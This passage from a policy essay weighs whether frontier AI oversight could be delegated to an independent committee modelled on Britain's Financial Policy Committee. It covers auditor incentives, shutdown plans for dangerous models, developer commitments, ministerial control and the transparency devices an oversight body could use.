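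Private auditors could do some of the work, and governments have begun to rely on them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026). Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, supports a role for auditors but cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how it can go wrong. Auditors underreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. After the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

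The six companies that met the White House task force on 3 December will choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A government could copy the arrangement that worked better there without waiting for a science of AI safety, because it concerns who pays the auditor rather than what the auditor measures.

Reputation is harder to carry over. The Bank of England's approval rating had fallen a long way by 2009, but people knew what the Bank was. A new AI body would have no reputation, and politicians could not easily give it one, since 39 per cent of the Americans in Labow's poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Tucker relies on officials wanting the respect of outside experts, but many AI experts work for the frontier companies. An official who hopes to join one of these companies later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nguyen and colleagues propose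 conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers so that evaluators do not treat the job as a route to a frontier company.

One advantage of starting from nothing is that the founders of an AI body could decide what it must publish before a habit of secrecy takes hold. Tucker calls traditional bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors insisted that they could not publish the condition of individual firms, so legislators could not judge the supervisors until a firm had failed.

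### Repairing the damage

Most losses in a financial crisis are losses of money, and central banks can create money. The Bank of England stopped the panic in the gilt market in 2022 by buying bonds, which it soon sold again. Central banks can usually repair the damage, though never completely, as the lasting harm after 2008 shows. Mehta cites the lack of an equivalent for AI as one point where the comparison with banking fails.

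A reasonable objection is that people can undo a lot of AI harm, since companies can restore data from backups, compensate customers and withdraw a bad model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its two newest models, and in practice the company had to cut off everyone. This worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. A similar order would not reach a stolen copy or undo what a user had already done with a model's help.

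A committee can sensibly accept less risk of a disaster that kills most people than of a banking crisis. A legislature can tolerate a banking breakdown once in a hundred years because the country will survive and learn from it. In 2019, for example, the British committee could look back at the years before the 2008 crisis and conclude that its normal buffer was too low. Nobody could learn that way from a disaster that killed most people. A committee trying to prevent one would have to act on weak evidence, which is when unelected officials find it hardest to justify their decisions.

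Living wills, the plans large banks write for their own orderly failure, carry over fairly well as a way to limit damage. Mehta would have AI developers write similar plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model. To write a useful plan, a company has to find out, before an emergency, which hospitals, banks or internal teams depend on the model.

### The temptation to carry on

AI creates a commitment problem at least as strong as the one in finance. The benefits of a new model come immediately, while the harm may never come or may fall on other people. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. His own company, Anthropic, illustrates how hard it is to keep a promise in these conditions. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause or halt under some circumstances, but the 2026 version replaced these commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports, as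 Mehta notes.

The same company has since given the best evidence that a developer can hold itself back for a while. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and it reported that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That small gap also explains why the delay was short. A rule that bound all the American companies would let each of them wait longer without losing ground to the others.

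A domestic rule cannot do the same for countries. According to the same announcement, the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. Bank regulators set up the Basel Committee to agree on minimum standards, but their problem was milder because a country whose banks were a little safer than its neighbours' did not fear for its security. An independent AI committee could stop a minister from quietly abandoning a policy, but it could not make the policy safe for a country to follow alone.

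The argument for delegation also has a gap here, because most governments do not yet have a long-term AI policy that a minister could be tempted to drop. Legislators would have to adopt one before they could ask anyone to protect it.

### Tucker's conditions and an AI committee

Suppose Britain created a Frontier AI Committee modelled on the Financial Policy Committee. Officials and outside experts would sit on it, a minister would write to it every year, and it could direct an AI regulator using tools that Parliament had approved. Its objective would be to protect the country from severe harm caused by frontier AI. Tucker has not applied his four conditions to such a body, so the verdicts here are inferences from his reasoning.

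The condition that society has settled preferences is only partly met. People want AI under human control and most want it developed more slowly, but nobody has established what they would give up for these goals or how they weigh them against competition with China. Parliament could help meet the condition by debating and voting on how much risk the country will accept.

Oversight of frontier AI does not meet the condition of a clear objective. "Severe harm" is as vague as "financial stability", and it has no stress test to give it a meaning. A narrower task would be better. Parliament could ask the committee to make sure that electricity, payments and hospitals keep working through an AI-assisted cyberattack of a stated severity. This is close to Tucker's resilience standard, and officials could rehearse the response. But it would leave out the loss of control over an advanced AI system,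 which is the danger that leads many people to want a committee.

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting this condition for delegation, because the commitment problem is real. Delegation would help resist pressure from ministers who want growth before an election and from companies that want to release a model before their rivals. It would help much less against the fear of falling behind another country, and it cannot help until there is a policy to commit to.

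As with mortgages, whether officials would have to make large distributional choices depends on the tool. A duty on all developers to report incidents burdens them all and favours nobody in particular. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models could keep whoever is ahead when it starts in the lead, and it would affect which jobs disappear and when. The longer list of conditions that Money and Banking reprints also rules out decisions that materially shift the distribution of political power, and decisions about who may build the most capable AI could do that. A committee could meet this condition if it had reporting and testing powers, but not if it set the pace of AI.

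The Financial Policy Committee may not aim a direction at a single named firm, and an AI committee would presumably face the same limit. But there are few frontier AI developers. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a rule for "developers above a certain size" might in effect name them.

Supporters of an AI committee can reply that Demekas found financial stability met only one of the four conditions, yet its committees have still done useful work. This is a fair point against treating the conditions as a checklist. But the British committee could rely on capital and experienced supervisors to make up for a vague objective, and an AI committee would have neither. Tucker also argues that delegating a task that could never meet his principles creates a legitimacy problem that better agency design cannot fix, whereas keeping a suitable task under political control loses only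 the benefits of delegation. This favours delegating the narrow tasks now and keeping the rest with ministers.

### If a minister took the chair

A council led by a minister meets the conditions that an independent committee does not. A minister can legitimately decide how much growth to give up for safety, and voters know whom to blame. The United States already has something similar, an AI task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). That may slow it down, but when people disagree this much about AI, elected politicians and the officials who answer to them should be the ones to settle the disagreement.

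The US government's use of its power over AI companies this year is the case against it. The Commerce Secretary's June order came three days after Anthropic launched the models. Anthropic says it arrived on a Friday evening without details of the security concern. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reason to fear cyberattacks, but objects that it acted alone, without published standards, and seemed to concentrate on one company. Outsiders had to choose between trusting evidence the government would not disclose and trusting a company with an interest in the result. Earlier in the year, the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and a federal court blocked the measure.

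Ministers can also leave a power unused, as Treasury Secretaries have done with designation. Edge and Liang's early evidence on finance ministries and the countercyclical buffer is more encouraging, so a minister-led council won't necessarily be inactive. But its members can intervene too much in one company and too little in the industry as a whole.

American legislators cannot choose freely between the two designs, because on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will (Mukunda 2026, *AI has no future without credible regulation*). Wilf-Townsend concludes that an independent federal AI agency is no longer an option, and proposes placing licensed private auditors, overseen by a federal agency, between the president and the companies. The British Parliament faces no such obstacle. It could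 let a minister decide how much risk to accept and whether to stop a release, while an independent body runs the tests and publishes the results. The minister could still overrule the testers, but not without people noticing. Demekas and Tucker both recommend dividing the work in this way for finance.

### Devices that work without a number

Much of the British arrangement consists of procedures that make officials explain themselves, which do not depend on measurement. Other parts work only if everyone accepts a measure.

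| Device | Does it need an agreed measure? | Could an AI body use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy statement for each power | No | Yes |
| Yearly letter from a minister, with a written reply | No | Yes |
| Hearings before legislators | No | Yes, with some evidence in private |
| Comply or explain | No | Yes, if a regulator has power to act on the advice |
| Trigger tied to an event, such as the theft of a model | Only a definition of the event | Yes |
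| Rehearsal of a stated shock | Only for that shock | Yes, for cyberattacks and outages |
| Minimum ratio, like the Tier 1 ratio | Yes | No |
| Buffer that rises with an index | Yes | No |

The sorting is an inference, and an obvious objection is that everything in the top half is talk. Critics call the American council a book report club, even though it has a form of comply or explain, and ministers used their letters to the British committee mainly to ask for growth. But the council's recommendations are weak because Congress gave it little power over the agencies, and the British committee uses the same devices alongside orders that regulators must obey. Published reasons also help protect people from strong powers, which is where they most need protection. The Commerce Department could not have issued its June order in the same way if it had been required to publish the standards for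 using its powers beforehand.

Mehta considers the objection that the scores in the bottom half of the scheme are estimates built on other estimates, and that ratios and tiers might make AI oversight look rigorous when it is not. Mehta replies that the scores are there for a pilot to test and perhaps disprove. That is a good answer for researchers. Once a law depends on a score, however, companies will plan around it and officials will be reluctant to admit that it was wrong, so a pilot would be more useful if nothing yet depended on the result.

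Oversight of AI also has to limit openness in a way that finance seldom does, because some findings about AI models would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving the detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classifying the most dangerous details. They want these levels of secrecy fixed at the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined what counts as secret. Legislators with security clearance would have to question the oversight body on the public's behalf about anything it could not publish.

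An AI body could build a track record faster than a financial one. With the invented odds used earlier, a good committee would need eight correct predictions in a row to stand out clearly from a bad one, which would take eight years at one a year. Developers release new models every few months, so a body that published a prediction before each major release, for example about which hacking tasks the model would manage, could make four a year and reach eight in two years. Its wrong predictions would also be public, so legislators would know within a few years whether its judgement was good enough to trust with a ratio.
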